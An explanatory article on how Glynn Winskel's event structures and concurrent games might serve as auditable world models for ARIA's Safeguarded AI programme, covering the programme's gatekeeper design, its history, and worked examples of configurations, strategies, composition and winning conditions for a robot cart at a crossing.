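# Glynn Winskel's event structures and concurrent games as models of an AI system and its environment

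## What is the proposal to use event structures as world models for safe AI?

An event structure describes a process by specifying which events can happen in it, what each event depends on, and which events rule one another out. Computer scientists use event structures to reason about systems in which many things happen at once, such as programs that exchange messages or processors that share a memory. In 2026 the projects of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) included one titled "Event Structures as World Models". It belongs to Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to put mathematical guarantees on what AI systems do. In this programme, a world model is a formal description of an AI system's environment that people can read, audit and check the system's behaviour against. (In machine learning, the phrase often means a predictor that a neural network learns.) The proposal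 is to write this formal description as an event structure.

Glynn Winskel, a theoretical computer scientist and Fellow of the Royal Society, contributed much to the theory of event structures. He spent twelve years at Aarhus University in Denmark, where he established the research centre BRICS (Basic Research in Computer Science), and returned to Cambridge in 2000. On retiring from his Cambridge chair he became a professor at Strathclyde in 2020, and he was Chief Scientist at Huawei from 2021 to 2024, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Glynn Winskel FRS*. Queen Mary University of London's Centre for Fundamentals of AI and Computational Theory also lists his papers on its *Publications* page. The Royal Society highlights the use of his early work in verifying cryptographic protocols and in analysing "relaxed memory", where a processor lets memory operations take effect out of their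 written order. He later developed a theory of games in which a system and its environment move concurrently, with probabilistic and quantum versions.

### The design of Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, argued in *Safeguarded AI* (2024) that existing tests of AI models cover too few cases. Evaluators put a finite set of questions to a model and estimate how often it answers unsafely, while red teams of skilled users try to provoke an unsafe answer. Either method can find a fault, but neither gives much confidence that no fault remains, because users will later run the model in ways the testers never tried. Dalrymple therefore wanted a bound on the probability of harm that holds for every member of an infinite family of starting conditions, and only a proof can give such a bound.

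Take the balancing of an electricity grid, one of the early applications Dalrymple had in mind. The work would go roughly as follows.

1. People who know the grid, with AI assistants, write the world model: how demand varies, how storage charges and drains, how lines fail. Humans audit it, since everything afterwards rests on it.
2. They write a safety specification, a formal statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. For the grid it might cap the probability of a blackout.
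3. Engineers train a controller, typically a neural network, and favour one whose behaviour is easy to verify.
4. An AI system searches for a proof that the controller, composed with the world model, meets the specification. It outputs a proof certificate, which a simple and separately verified program can check.

Dalrymple called the whole arrangement a "gatekeeper". He also wanted a monitor that compares incoming data with the world model while the controller runs, and a more cautious backup controller to take over when verification of the main one fails.

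The claims to prove have a common shape. If a condition A holds of the system's trajectory x at time t₀, then the probability that B holds at a later time t₁ lies within a stated range:

A(x, t₀) ⟹ p ≤ Pr[B(x, t₁)] ≤ q.

If B is "a blackout has occurred", the relevant number is q. Specifications can also be counterfactual. Dalrymple gives the example of a bound on the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

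A barrier certificate, one of the kinds on Dalrymple's list, can be much easier to check than to find. In its simplest form, it is a function on the system's states that is zero or less at every permitted starting state, is positive at every unsafe state, and never increases as the system runs. No run can therefore get from a permitted starting state to an unsafe one. Checking the certificate means checking these three conditions. Finding such a function for a large system may be very hard, and the design leaves that to an AI system nobody has to trust.

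However, the proof is about the model and only indirectly about the grid. If the engineers treated two line failures as independent when one in fact causes the other, the grid may still black out even though the certificate is valid. The proof's usefulness therefore depends a good deal on whether the language people use to write world models makes dependence and independence easy to state and audit.

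### What the theory strand had to deliver

The strand labelled TA1.1 was responsible for that language. ARIA (2024) opened the programme's first funding call with £3.5m. The mathematicians had to define a syntax, meaning operators for combining small models into larger ones and data structures that software can store and version-control. They also had to define a formal semantics, which fixes what each expression means. Both had to cover world models, probabilistic specifications, neural controllers and certificates. The result was to be a single document about as long as a dissertation.

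Dalrymple wanted what he called a meta-ontology, a general framework in which others could write many different catalogues of the kinds of thing the world contains. Differential equations are an existing framework of this kind. The framework had to allow continuous quantities such as voltage as well as finite lists of states. It also had to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which comes only with a set of possibilities. Dalrymple kept Knightian uncertainty because some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability measure.

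Event structures were not an obvious candidate in 2024. In an appendix on the modelling languages he hoped to unify, Dalrymple listed differential equations, Markov processes, hybrid systems, Petri nets and several families of probabilistic models, but not event structures. Petri nets, which describe a process by tokens moving between places, are closely related to event structures, and Winskel has worked on translating one into the other.

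*Programme Discussion Report* (Dalrymple, 2024), which covers a two-day meeting in Birmingham in March 2024, records an emerging agreement that systems would belong to one mathematical category and specifications to another, with certificates as maps relating the two. One breakout group also suggested a stretch goal, estimated to take three extra person-years, of extracting a notion of time from descriptions of systems that have no time axis. An event structure is such a description, because it orders events by dependency and has no clock. The report does not mention this connection.

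### The record of the project

Few documents record the proposal. In 2024 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed 22 theory projects, including "Two-dimensional Kripke Semantics and World Models", under Alex Kavvos of Bristol. Kavvos studies programming languages, type theory and category theory, and is now Associate Professor in Logic and Programming Languages, according to the University of Bristol's *Dr Alex Kavvos* page.

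Kripke semantics is the standard way to give meaning to statements about what may or must happen. It uses a set of states and a relation between them: "possibly P" is true at a state if P is true at some state related to it. The relation records that a change can occur, but not how. Kavvos's two-dimensional version adds evidence for each change and an "information order" on the states. ARIA described the project's aim as creating logics and frameworks that would model state-based systems and also serve as certificates. The underlying theory predates the award. *Two-dimensional Kripke Semantics I* (Kavvos, 2024) showed how Kripke's account of modal logic corresponds to the category-theoretic one that grew out of programming languages and type theory.

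By June 2026, the project's title on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page had changed to "Event Structures as World Models", though it kept its place on the list and was still under Kavvos's name. The page marked the project as active in August 2026. Only one other title of the 22 had changed, by a single word. ARIA gives the project lead and university for the new title but no statement of aims, so these public lists don't show what Kavvos set out to do with event structures.

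The University of Bristol's research portal lists two year-long projects with Kavvos as principal investigator, one from 15 September 2024 to 14 September 2025 and one from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. The timing suggests that these correspond to the two ARIA titles. A change of subject between them would also fit the funding design, since Dalrymple had said that theory researchers should not be too attached to their initial projects and might switch problems every quarter or even every month.

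Winskel's connection to the project is its subject. He is not on any of ARIA's three lists, and the titles of his recent papers don't suggest a link to Safeguarded AI, including "Distributed Strategies—Past and Future", his survey in the April 2025 issue of *ACM SIGLOG News*. On this evidence, any opinion about AI safety attributed to him would be a guess.

There is a plausible mathematical route from Kavvos's first title to the second. Kavvos's 2024 paper is subtitled "Presheaves". A presheaf attaches a set of data to each state or stage of a process, with rules for carrying the data from one stage to another. Queen Mary University of London lists a 1999 paper by Winskel titled "Event Structures as Presheaves —Two Representation Theorems". The partial histories of an event structure also have an information order, because a longer history contains the shorter ones it extends. Someone who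 wanted concrete world models for a two-dimensional Kripke semantics could reasonably have turned to event structures. It is unknown whether Kavvos reasoned this way.

### ECSYM, the earlier project

Winskel's main funded programme on these ideas was ECSYM ("Events, Causality and Symmetry"), a European Research Council project (grant 267916) that began in the early 2010s, more than a decade before the proposal. Winskel led it at Cambridge, with Marcelo Fiore, Martin Hyland and Andrew Pitts as senior researchers.

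ECSYM grew out of a renewed interest in causal models, also called "true concurrency" models, which include event structures and Petri nets. These models record that two events are independent, whereas simpler models treat the two possible orders of the events as separate possibilities. ECSYM's objectives included developing new techniques for causal reasoning about events, adding probability and time to the models, and finding methods for applying them to distributed and parallel computation and systems biology. None of these objectives concerned AI safety, and the programme that would later use event structures for that purpose did not yet exist.

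Queen Mary University of London's list of Winskel's publications from those years shows that they partly follow the plan and go beyond it in one area. Papers from 2012 and 2013 deal with rule-based models of the kind biologists use for molecular pathways. A larger group is about games. "Concurrent Strategies", with Silvain Rideau, came out in 2011. Papers on winning conditions, payoff and imperfect information followed in 2012 and 2013, and one on symmetry in 2014. Papers on probabilistic and quantum strategies appeared from 2013 on. Time, which the team had hoped to add together with probability, is in none of the titles, an omission that would matter for a grid controller that has to act within seconds.

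The games are probably the part of this work most directly relevant to Safeguarded AI. An event structure alone can describe an environment, but a game also marks which events belong to the system and which to its surroundings, a division required for a certificate about a controller in its environment. This connection to AI is a later interpretation of the mathematics, as the ECSYM team was not working on AI controllers.

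### How the programme changed in 2025 and 2026

The programme Kavvos joined in 2024 had a machine-learning strand, for which ARIA had set aside £18m. A single institution was to fine-tune frontier models to write world models, search for proofs and train verifiable controllers. ARIA cancelled the strand in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought models would soon gain many of the abilities he had meant to pay for without ARIA's funding. By then, he would more likely than not have selected no team.

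ARIA also changed the programme's applications, dropping a planned call for cyber-physical projects and turning to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading example became a formally verified firewall to protect the connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which have moved from dedicated wires to the internet. He then moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it started, took over as director.

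In the *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann moved the £18m into tooling. Ammann also dropped Dalrymple's aim of building an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, judging that a timely consensus had become less likely, and turned to making society more resilient. The programme now aims first at secure software and hardware, and later at power grids and clinical trials. In its call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA (2026) argued that formal methods can confine a system's behaviour to its specification and so remove whole classes of attack. By November 2026, ARIA had announced eight such projects on its *Safeguarded AI* page, with £22m between them, on problems from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

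Accounts of what this meant for the mathematicians differ. The mathematician John Baez reported in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, a November 2025 post on his blog Azimuth, that Dalrymple had separated all but a few theory teams from the main project and let the separated teams work on what they liked. The main project kept software for programming with category theory, a general framework for assembling systems from parts (the "double operadic theory of systems"), and some example applications. A small group was to describe this work in a 300-page document by September 2026. Baez was writing as an outsider and apologised in advance for errors. ARIA said when Ammann took over that the contracts, funding and objectives of the tooling teams would not change. Both accounts can be true, because a team can keep its funding and objectives even if the people building the common language no longer wait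 for its results.

Event structures probably fit the programme's new aims better than the old ones, at least in subject. Ammann names the step from single-process programs to true concurrency as one way the programme should extend what people can verify. Her list of possible applications includes cache coherence, distributed protocols and the memory models of multicore chips, areas where event structures already have a track record. Much of the world model for a piece of concurrent software consists of discrete events, such as messages, memory operations and an attacker's moves, whereas a world model for a power grid has to cover weather, demand and physics. Ammann still wants a framework that covers continuous dynamics, which event structures do not describe on their own.

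Little time is left, since the programme ends in late 2027, according to Ammann's thesis. If the second entry on the Bristol portal is the event-structures project, its funded year ended on 30 September 2026.

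## How does an event structure represent causality, independence and conflict?

Nielsen, Plotkin and Winskel (1981) introduced event structures while seeking a theory of concurrent computation that combined Carl Adam Petri's nets with Dana Scott's domains. Petri nets describe a system by its events and their effects on local states, while domains describe a computation by the information it has produced so far. They introduced event structures as a halfway point between the two, and hoped these would be of some interest in their own right.

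### The definition

*Event Structures, Stable Families and Concurrent Games* (Winskel, 2017) defines an event structure as a triple (E, ≤, Con), where E is a set of events. An event is a single occurrence, such as "the cart enters the crossing for the third time". It has no significant duration and happens at most once in any history.

The relation ≤ is a partial order, causal dependency. If e′ ≤ e and the two are different events, e can occur only after e′ has occurred. Con, the consistency relation, is a non-empty collection of finite sets of events, namely those whose members can all occur in one history. There are four axioms:

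- **Finite causes.** Every event depends on finitely many events: {e′ | e′ ≤ e} is finite.
- **Possible events.** Every event can occur in some history: {e} ∈ Con.
- **Subsets.** If some events can occur together, so can any selection of them: Y ⊆ X ∈ Con ⟹ Y ∈ Con.
- **Pasts.** If some events can occur together, they can also occur together with anything they depend on: X ∈ Con and e ≤ e′ ∈ X ⟹ X ∪ {e} ∈ Con.

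The finite-causes axiom has the most consequences for a world model. Winskel (1987) derived it in *Event Structures* from Scott's thesis that computable functions are continuous, which roughly means that any finite piece of output needs only a finite piece of input. An event that needed infinitely many inputs would break this rule, because no finite part of the input could trigger it. The axiom suits software but is awkward for physics. If a voltage climbs smoothly from 0 to 10 and the modeller makes every value it passes an event, each event has infinitely many predecessors, which the axiom forbids. The modeller has to choose a finite number of thresholds instead.

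A configuration is a possible partial history. Formally, it is a set x of events that is consistent (every finite subset of x is in Con) and down-closed (if e is in x, so is everything e depends on). The smallest configuration containing e is the causal history of e, [e] = {e′ | e′ ≤ e}.

Two events e and e′ are concurrent if {e, e′} ∈ Con and neither depends on the other, so an event structure needs no separate relation for concurrency. Concurrent events can occur in either order, and a configuration containing both does not record which came first. Concurrency is weaker than probabilistic independence, which is defined only once the events have probabilities.

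Many examples need only conflicts between pairs of events. The simpler form (E, ≤, #) replaces Con with a symmetric conflict relation, where e # e′ means that e and e′ cannot both occur in one history. Winskel gives two typical reasons for a conflict: the events are physically incompatible, as when one place would have to hold two values at once, or they compete for the same resource. No event conflicts with itself, the finite-causes axiom still holds, and later events inherit conflict:

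e # e′ and e′ ≤ e″ ⟹ e # e″.

If e and e″ occurred in one history, that history would also contain e′, because e″ depends on e′. But e and e′ conflict, so no history can contain both. A modeller therefore has to write down only the basic conflicts, and the rest follow.

A structure with # becomes one with Con if we count a finite set as consistent whenever no two of its members conflict, as the *event structure* page of the mathematics wiki nLab explains. Translating the other way can lose information. Van Glabbeek and Plotkin, in *Configuration Structures, Event Structures and Petri Nets*, describe three events of which any two can happen but never all three. For example, three robots might each need a battery when there are only two single-use batteries. No two robots conflict, so # cannot express this restriction, but Con can express it by leaving out the set of all three events.

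### A cart at a crossing

Suppose a robot cart approaches a crossing that has a sensor on each side. The model has five events: l and r (the left and right sensors detect a person), s (the cart stops for good before the crossing), g (it enters the crossing) and d (it leaves the crossing). The only dependency between different events is g ≤ d, and the only basic conflict is s # g. Since d depends on g, the inheritance rule gives s # d, so a cart that has stopped can never leave the crossing.

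The sensor events are concurrent with each other and with everything the cart does, so any of their four combinations can go with any of the cart's four partial histories. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 configurations:

| | Nothing yet | Stopped | Entered | Entered and left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detection | ∅ | {s} | {g} | {g, d} |
| Left only | {l} | {l, s} | {l, g} | {l, g, d} |
| Right only | {r} | {r, s} | {r, g} | {r, g, d} |
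| Both | {l, r} | {l, r, s} | {l, r, g} | {l, r, g, d} |

The other 16 subsets of the five events contain d without g, or s together with g or d.

Some of these configurations are dangerous, such as {l, g}, in which a sensor has detected a person and the cart has entered. The model still includes them because a world model covers whatever can happen, including outcomes that the safety specification forbids. The configuration {l, g} doesn't record whether the detection came before or after the cart entered, and the controller is clearly at fault only if it came before. A rule like "never enter after a detection" therefore has to be checked against the path through the configurations, rather than {l, g} alone.

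The model also doesn't specify who controls each event, so games mark each one as a move of Player (the system) or Opponent (its environment). This form of event structure can't directly express that either sensor is enough to make the cart stop. Adding l ≤ s and r ≤ s would make the cart wait for both sensors, and events with alternative causes need an extension of the theory.

### Comparison with models based on states

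The cart's event structure has five events, one dependency and one basic conflict. A more common model lists the cart's global states and the steps between them, which takes 16 states, one for each configuration, and 28 steps. The cart has two complete histories, {l, r, s} and {l, r, g, d}. The events of the first can occur in 6 orders and those of the second in 12, so a model that lists orderings has 18 complete runs.

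With n independent events, there are 2ⁿ states and n! orderings, but an event structure needs only n events. For n = 20, that is about a million states and 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. The comparison is a little unfair to state-based models, since engineers usually write them as separate components too, and the numbers grow this quickly only when a tool multiplies the components out. Listing the event structure's configurations would also produce 2ⁿ of them.

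An event structure differs from a list of orderings in meaning as well as in size, because it distinguishes independent events from events that can merely happen in either order. A model that lists "a then b" and "b then a" may describe two unconnected machines, or two machines sharing a lock that makes one wait for the other. The event structure for the unconnected machines has two concurrent events. The one for the lock has four, because "a goes first" and "a goes after b" are different events, as are the two corresponding events for b, and "a goes first" conflicts with "b goes first". This distinction is probably the main attraction for an auditor. If engineers assume that two power lines fail independently, the assumption appears as a missing dependency between two particular events, which a grid expert can question.

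### From Petri nets to event structures

Instead of writing out every occurrence by hand for a machine that repeats itself, engineers can write a Petri net and derive the event structure from it. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions. A transition can fire when each of its input places holds a token. Firing removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place. The distribution of tokens is the net's marking, or global state.

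If we leave out the sensors and let the cart come back to the crossing after each trip, the net has three places (waiting, inside, stopped), with one token on "waiting". The transition "enter" moves the token from "waiting" to "inside", "leave" moves it back, and "stop" moves it from "waiting" to "stopped".

A transition can fire many times, so it isn't an event in the sense above. Nielsen and colleagues identify an event with one firing together with the token history that led to it, ignoring the order of concurrent firings. They unfold the net into an "occurrence net", which has one condition for each stay of a token on a place and one event for each firing. Two events are in direct conflict if they need the same token, and events that depend on them inherit the conflict. Nielsen and colleagues showed that any two elements of the occurrence net are related in exactly one of three ways: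 causal dependence, concurrency or conflict. Dropping the conditions and keeping the relations between events gives an event structure.

For the cart, the result is an infinite chain g₁, d₁, g₂, d₂ and so on, with a stop event branching off each time the cart is waiting. The first stop, s₁, needs the same token on "waiting" as g₁, so it conflicts with g₁ and with every event after g₁.

The 1981 construction covers finite nets in which a token never arrives at an occupied place. Van Glabbeek and Plotkin extended the correspondence to nets in which a place can hold more than one token, provided no transition returns a token to a place it took one from. This required a more general kind of event structure.

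### Building large models from parts

The theory strand of Safeguarded AI needed operators for combining small models into larger ones. The theory of event structures relies heavily on maps for this. A map f from E to E′ sends events of E to events of E′, but may be undefined on some. It must send every configuration of E to a configuration of E′, and never send two events of one configuration to the same event. If f(e) is defined, the occurrence of e in E is at the same time an occurrence of f(e) in E′.

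The full crossing, for example, has a map to the cart alone that sends s, g and d to themselves and is undefined for l and r. Winskel proves that any such map f reflects dependency, meaning that if e and e′ are in the same configuration and f(e′) ≤ f(e), then e′ ≤ e. A larger system can therefore add dependencies to those of its components but cannot drop any. Suppose the cart's maker supplies the small model, with g ≤ d, and someone else models the whole warehouse. If there is a map from the warehouse to the cart, every warehouse event that maps to the cart's leaving depends on one that maps to its entering. The auditor can examine the small model once and then check the map.

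Adding a dependency follows the same pattern. If the controller stops only after the left sensor fires, we get a new event structure with l ≤ s, and the function that sends each event to itself is a map from the new structure to the original. This function is not a map in the other direction, because {s} is a configuration of the original but not of the new structure. Strategies will also be maps of this general kind.

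Maps also determine the product, a construction that puts two models side by side and lets some of their events synchronise. Winskel warned that the product is clumsy to define directly on event structures with a single global order ≤. He instead worked with a more permissive kind, in which each configuration has its own order, and translated the result back. The translation replaces each event with one new event for each way it can come about. A practical modelling tool would have to hide this renaming, or users would struggle to recognise their own events.

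### Infinite unfoldings and finite prefixes

An obvious objection is that the cart's unfolding is infinite, although its net has only three markings. Even a finite unfolding can be large. Independence keeps it small, but repeated choice makes it grow because conflicting histories never merge. A system that makes n two-way choices in a row can have as few as n + 1 states and yet unfold into more than 2ⁿ events.

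In the early 1990s, Kenneth McMillan found a way to avoid building the infinite unfolding. His algorithm labels each new event e with the marking that the net reaches by firing exactly the events in [e]. If a suitable earlier event led to the same marking, the future after e repeats the future after that event, so the algorithm treats e as a cut-off and builds nothing beyond it. For the cart, it adds g₁, s₁ and d₁, then g₂ and s₂. The last two lead to the same markings as g₁ and s₁, so it stops with five events. The result is a complete finite prefix, which represents every reachable marking and every transition that can fire from one.

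The choice of which event to cut needs care. Esparza, Römer and Vogler (2000), in *An Improvement of McMillan's Unfolding Algorithm*, give a small net for which cutting off whichever event comes later loses a reachable marking. The comparison has to follow a suitable order on configurations. McMillan compared their sizes, which is correct but sometimes wasteful, since it never cuts off either of two histories of equal length. Esparza and colleagues found an order that always separates two different configurations when no place can hold more than one token. The number of events that are not cut-offs then never exceeds the number of reachable markings. They tried both versions on a workstation with 48 MB of memory:

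| System | Reachable states | Events, McMillan | Events, improved | Time, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion circuit, 11 cells | over 10¹¹ | 9,185 | 9,185 | 418 s |
| Slotted ring protocol, 6 nodes | 3.7 × 10⁷ | 31,104 | 3,216 | 11 s |
| Slotted ring protocol, 10 nodes | 8.1 × 10¹² | did not finish | 86,160 | 15,548 s |
| Milner's scheduler, 12 tasks | 74,264 | 22,555 | 104 | 0.13 s |

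These savings are large, but they come from systems with a lot of concurrency. The bound on the prefix's size is also a poor guide to the time needed to build it. To find the next event, the algorithm looks for combinations of conditions that would let a transition fire, and in the worst case the number of combinations may grow like the number of reachable states raised to the power of the number of the transition's inputs. *On-the-fly Unfolding with Optimal Exploration for Linear Temporal Logic Model Checking*, from 2023, still describes this enumeration as a serious limitation of traditional unfolding methods.

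Using the prefix can be hard too. Deciding whether the system can deadlock is NP-complete in the size of the prefix. Heljanko (2000), in *Model Checking with Finite Complete Prefixes Is PSPACE-Complete*, proved that checking richer properties, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

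So the reply to the objection works for finite-state systems and for questions about which states they can reach. *Taking Complete Finite Prefixes To High Level, Symbolically* (Würdemann, Chatain, Haar and Panneke, 2023) goes somewhat further, building prefixes for nets whose tokens carry data, including a class of nets with infinitely many reachable markings. These methods can readily handle a communication protocol or a memory controller, but not a power grid with continuous voltages, unless someone first replaces the voltages with a finite set of levels and shows that the replacement is safe.

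### The meaning of "cause"

"Causal" has a narrower meaning in this literature than in ordinary use. g ≤ d means that the cart cannot leave the crossing without having entered it. Entering need not lead to leaving, since {g} is itself a configuration, in which the cart may have broken down inside the crossing. Nielsen and colleagues already doubted the word "causality" and thought that "necessity may be better". Winskel makes a similar point with his own birth. His parents' meeting caused it, given what actually happened, but in another history they might have met without having him.

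In machine learning, "causal model" more often refers to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In Pearl's models, each variable is a function of its direct causes and random noise. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a fixed value and leaving the other functions unchanged. The causal effect is the resulting change in the other variables. A cause in this sense needn't be necessary for its effect. For example, wet roads cause accidents because drying the roads would make accidents rarer, even though accidents also happen on dry roads.

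An event structure supports a few conclusions about interventions. If someone prevents g₁, then d₁ cannot happen. A similar event may still happen, however, because each event is an individual occurrence with its own history. For example, if a power line can fail from an overload or from a storm, the model has two failure events. Preventing the overload removes only one of them, so the line may still fail.

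Checking Dalrymple's counterfactual bound on injuries requires comparing a history in which the controller acts with one in which it does nothing, and deciding what stays the same in both. Pearl's models do this by keeping the noise fixed and changing only the function that sets the controller's action. An event structure shows that the two histories conflict, but it has no rule for matching an injury in one with its absence in the other, so the modeller would have to add one.

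## How do games and strategies model an agent and its environment?

A game in this theory is an event structure with polarity, in which each event is marked + if it is a Player move and − if it is an Opponent move. Winskel (2016), in *Distributed Games and Strategies*, describes Player as the part of a system that people can control and program, and Opponent as the unforeseeable, uncontrollable environment. In the cart game, the detections l and r are Opponent moves, while s (stop), g (enter) and d (leave) are Player moves. Adding polarity does not change the 16 configurations. The game has no turns, so both sides may have moves available at the same configuration.

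### Strategies

A strategy describes how Player behaves in a game A. It consists of an event structure S with polarity and a total map σ: S → A that preserves polarity, where "total" means that σ sends every event of S to a move of the game. Player cannot break the rules because maps send configurations to configurations. S may leave out some of Player's moves, add dependencies, or contain several copies of one move. For example, a controller that stops the cart when either sensor fires has two copies of s, one after l and one after r. The copies are in conflict because the cart stops only once.

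A total map that preserves polarity is called a pre-strategy, and it must meet two further conditions to be a strategy. Without them, it can satisfy a requirement by leaving out the event that triggers it. Suppose engineers require the cart to stop if the left sensor detects a person. Under a pre-strategy whose only events are g and d, the cart drives straight through the crossing, yet the requirement is met because l never occurs.

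Receptivity means that Player accepts every Opponent move the game allows. If x is a configuration of S, and σx can grow to a configuration y of A by Opponent moves alone, then x must have exactly one extension x′ with σx′ = y. The pre-strategy with only g and d is not receptive, because the game allows l at the start and S has no event that σ maps to l.

Innocence restricts how a strategy can make moves wait for one another. S may add immediate dependencies to those already in the game only if they run from an Opponent move to a Player move. The controller can wait for a detection before it stops the cart, but it cannot make a person wait for the cart or fix the order in which the two sensors fire.

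A strategy also cannot fix the order of two of its own moves if the game leaves them independent. *Games and Strategies as Event Structures* (Castellan, Clairambault and colleagues, 2016) justifies this with the example of a network on which two packets may arrive in the reverse of the order in which Player sent them. If the cart had a horn, a controller could not guarantee that the horn sounds before the cart enters. The modeller could write that order into the game, or add an Opponent event confirming that the horn has sounded, which the controller can then wait for.

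Together the two conditions also exclude the rule "enter only if nobody has been detected yet". To express it, S would need one copy of l that blocks g and another that can occur only after g. The second copy would make an Opponent move depend on a Player move, which innocence forbids. This restriction is realistic for a system with delays, since a person may already be in front of the sensor while the signal is still on its way. For the cart to enter when the crossing is clear, the modeller has to include a "clear" reading as an event.

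### Composition and hiding

Most controllers consist of several parts, so modelling them requires a way to connect strategies. The theory does this with two operations on games. The dual A⊥ is A with Player and Opponent swapped, and A ∥ B is A and B side by side, with no dependencies or conflicts between them. A strategy from A to B is then a strategy in A⊥ ∥ B.

Suppose the cart has a sensor unit and a brake unit. Let A, B and C be games with one Player move each: l, an alarm a, and s. The sensor unit is a strategy σ: S → A⊥ ∥ B that sends a after l. The brake unit is a strategy τ: T → B⊥ ∥ C that makes the move s after a. The alarm is a Player move for the sensor unit and an Opponent move for the brake unit, as one would expect of a message. Composition takes two steps:

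1. **Synchronise.** Ignore polarity for the moment, and match configurations of S with configurations of T that contain the same moves of B. Combine their dependencies, and discard any match in which these form a loop. The remaining matches are the configurations of a new event structure, T ⊛ S. Here it is the chain l, a, s. Formally, T ⊛ S is a pullback: the most general event structure with maps to both sides that agree on the games. (To give the two sides a common target, the construction first extends σ with an identity map on C and τ with one on A.)
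2. **Hide.** Remove the moves of B, which are now internal, and keep the dependencies among the rest. The result is a strategy from A to C, written τ ⊙ σ. In the example, s now depends directly on l.

In this theory, a deadlock is a loop of dependencies. Castellan and colleagues give the example of a dealer who wants the money before handing over the drugs and a buyer who wants the drugs before paying. Both are willing to trade, but their combined dependencies form a loop, so nothing happens.

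### The copycat theorem

In *Concurrent Strategies*, Rideau and Winskel (2011) derived receptivity and innocence from a single requirement about the copycat strategy. Copycat is a strategy from A to A in which each Player move, in either copy of the game, waits for the matching Opponent move in the other copy. It acts like a cable that forwards detections in one direction and motor commands in the other. Adding a cable should change nothing, so copycat should be an identity for composition. Rideau and Winskel proved that composing a pre-strategy with copycat gives back the same pre-strategy, up to renaming of events, exactly when the pre-strategy is receptive and innocent.

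Copycat acts like a cable that introduces delay, and this delay exposes bad pre-strategies. Castellan and colleagues consider a program that can signal "Done" and a user who can click. One pre-strategy makes the click wait for "Done". After composition with copycat, the user can click at the far end of the cable without waiting, so the dependency disappears. If a Player move depends on an Opponent move, however, that dependency survives the delay. If a pre-strategy omits an Opponent move, copycat accepts the move anyway, so the composite has an event that the original lacked.

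The proof uses an order on configurations that Winskel calls the Scott order, in which y ⊑ x if one can get from x to y by removing Player moves and then adding Opponent moves. A pre-strategy σ is receptive and innocent exactly when, for every configuration x of S and every y ⊑ σx, there is exactly one x′ ⊑ x with σx′ = y. Category theorists call a map with this property a discrete fibration.

The theorem suggests that a strategy describes an AI controller correctly however slow the controller's connection to the world is. But the strategy cannot rely on the guarantees of fast, clocked hardware, such as signals arriving in order, unless the modeller writes them into the game.

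### Testing two controllers

A winning condition for a game is a set W of configurations that count as wins for Player. A strategy σ is winning if σx is in W for every configuration x of S at which Player has no further move. Opponent may have made any number of moves by then, including none. Equivalently, Winskel notes, Player wins every play against every counter-strategy.

Let W contain the configurations that satisfy "if l occurs, s occurs". The table compares two controllers, and one that does nothing.

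| Controller | Configurations where Player has no further move | Winning? |
|---|---|---|
| Can only stop, after l | ∅, {r}, {l, s}, {l, r, s} | Yes |
| Can stop after l, or enter and leave at any time | {g, d}, {g, d, r}, {l, s}, {l, r, s}, {g, d, l}, {g, d, l, r} | No |
| Makes no moves | ∅, {l}, {r}, {l, r} | No |

The controller that may enter fails at {g, d, l}, where the sensor has detected a person and the cart can no longer stop, because s conflicts with g. Any other strategy that lets the cart enter would also fail, because l can still occur after g, by receptivity, and no configuration containing g can contain s. So every winning strategy ensures that the cart never enters the crossing.

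This is probably a fault in the requirement, which counts a detection against the cart even if it comes after the cart has left. One fix is to change the game so that the left sensor gives one reading, either l or "clear", with the two in conflict. A controller that enters only after "clear" and stops after l is then winning.

Winskel defines winning conditions for games in general, so reading W as a safety specification, as Safeguarded AI uses the term, is an inference. It has some support, because a winning strategy must succeed whatever the environment does. But event structures have no clock, so winning means only that the cart stops at some point after the detection, not that it stops within half a second.

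If A and B have winning conditions, a strategy from A to B is winning when a win in A always comes with a win in B. Winskel reports that the composite of two winning strategies is also winning. Engineers could therefore agree on a condition for the alarm, check that the sensor unit guarantees it, and check separately that the brake unit stops the cart whenever the condition holds.

### When no controller can win

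We can add a second demand to the original cart game: if l does not occur, the cart must get across, so d must occur. No controller can then win, because Opponent can wait until the cart enters and then play l, so that the cart fails the demand to stop. If the cart never enters, it fails the demand to cross.

Here Opponent has a winning strategy. A game is *determined* if either Player or Opponent has one. Donald Martin proved that turn-based games are determined for a very wide class of winning conditions, the Borel sets. Winskel reports that this result extends to concurrent games that are race-free and have bounded concurrency. A game is race-free if, whenever a Player move and an Opponent move are both possible, they can occur together. It has bounded concurrency if no move of one side is concurrent with infinitely many moves of the other. The cart game meets both conditions. In such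 games, if no controller can meet a specification, the environment has a single strategy that defeats every controller, and engineers could study that strategy to see what to change.

In the games described so far, Player may react to any Opponent move. To model imperfect information, Winskel gives each move an access level and allows a move to depend only on moves at the same or a lower level. If the right sensor reports only to a control room, the modeller can put r at a higher level than the cart's moves, which rules out any strategy in which s waits for r. Determinacy can fail when information is imperfect. For example, if two people each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice, and one of them wins when the choices match, neither has a winning strategy.

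### Failures that hiding can erase

Hiding can conceal a failure that matters for safety. Suppose the sensor unit responds to l by sending either "ready" or "fault", and nothing determines which. The brake unit stops the cart after "ready" and does nothing after "fault". Before hiding, the composite has a configuration {l, fault} in which the cart never stops. Hiding removes both messages and leaves only l and s, with s after l, so the composite looks the same as a controller that always stops the cart.

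Checking the units separately would catch the error. The sensor unit may send either message, so the agreed condition has to allow both, and then the brake unit fails after "fault". Composing the units first and checking the result after the messages between them are hidden can miss the error.

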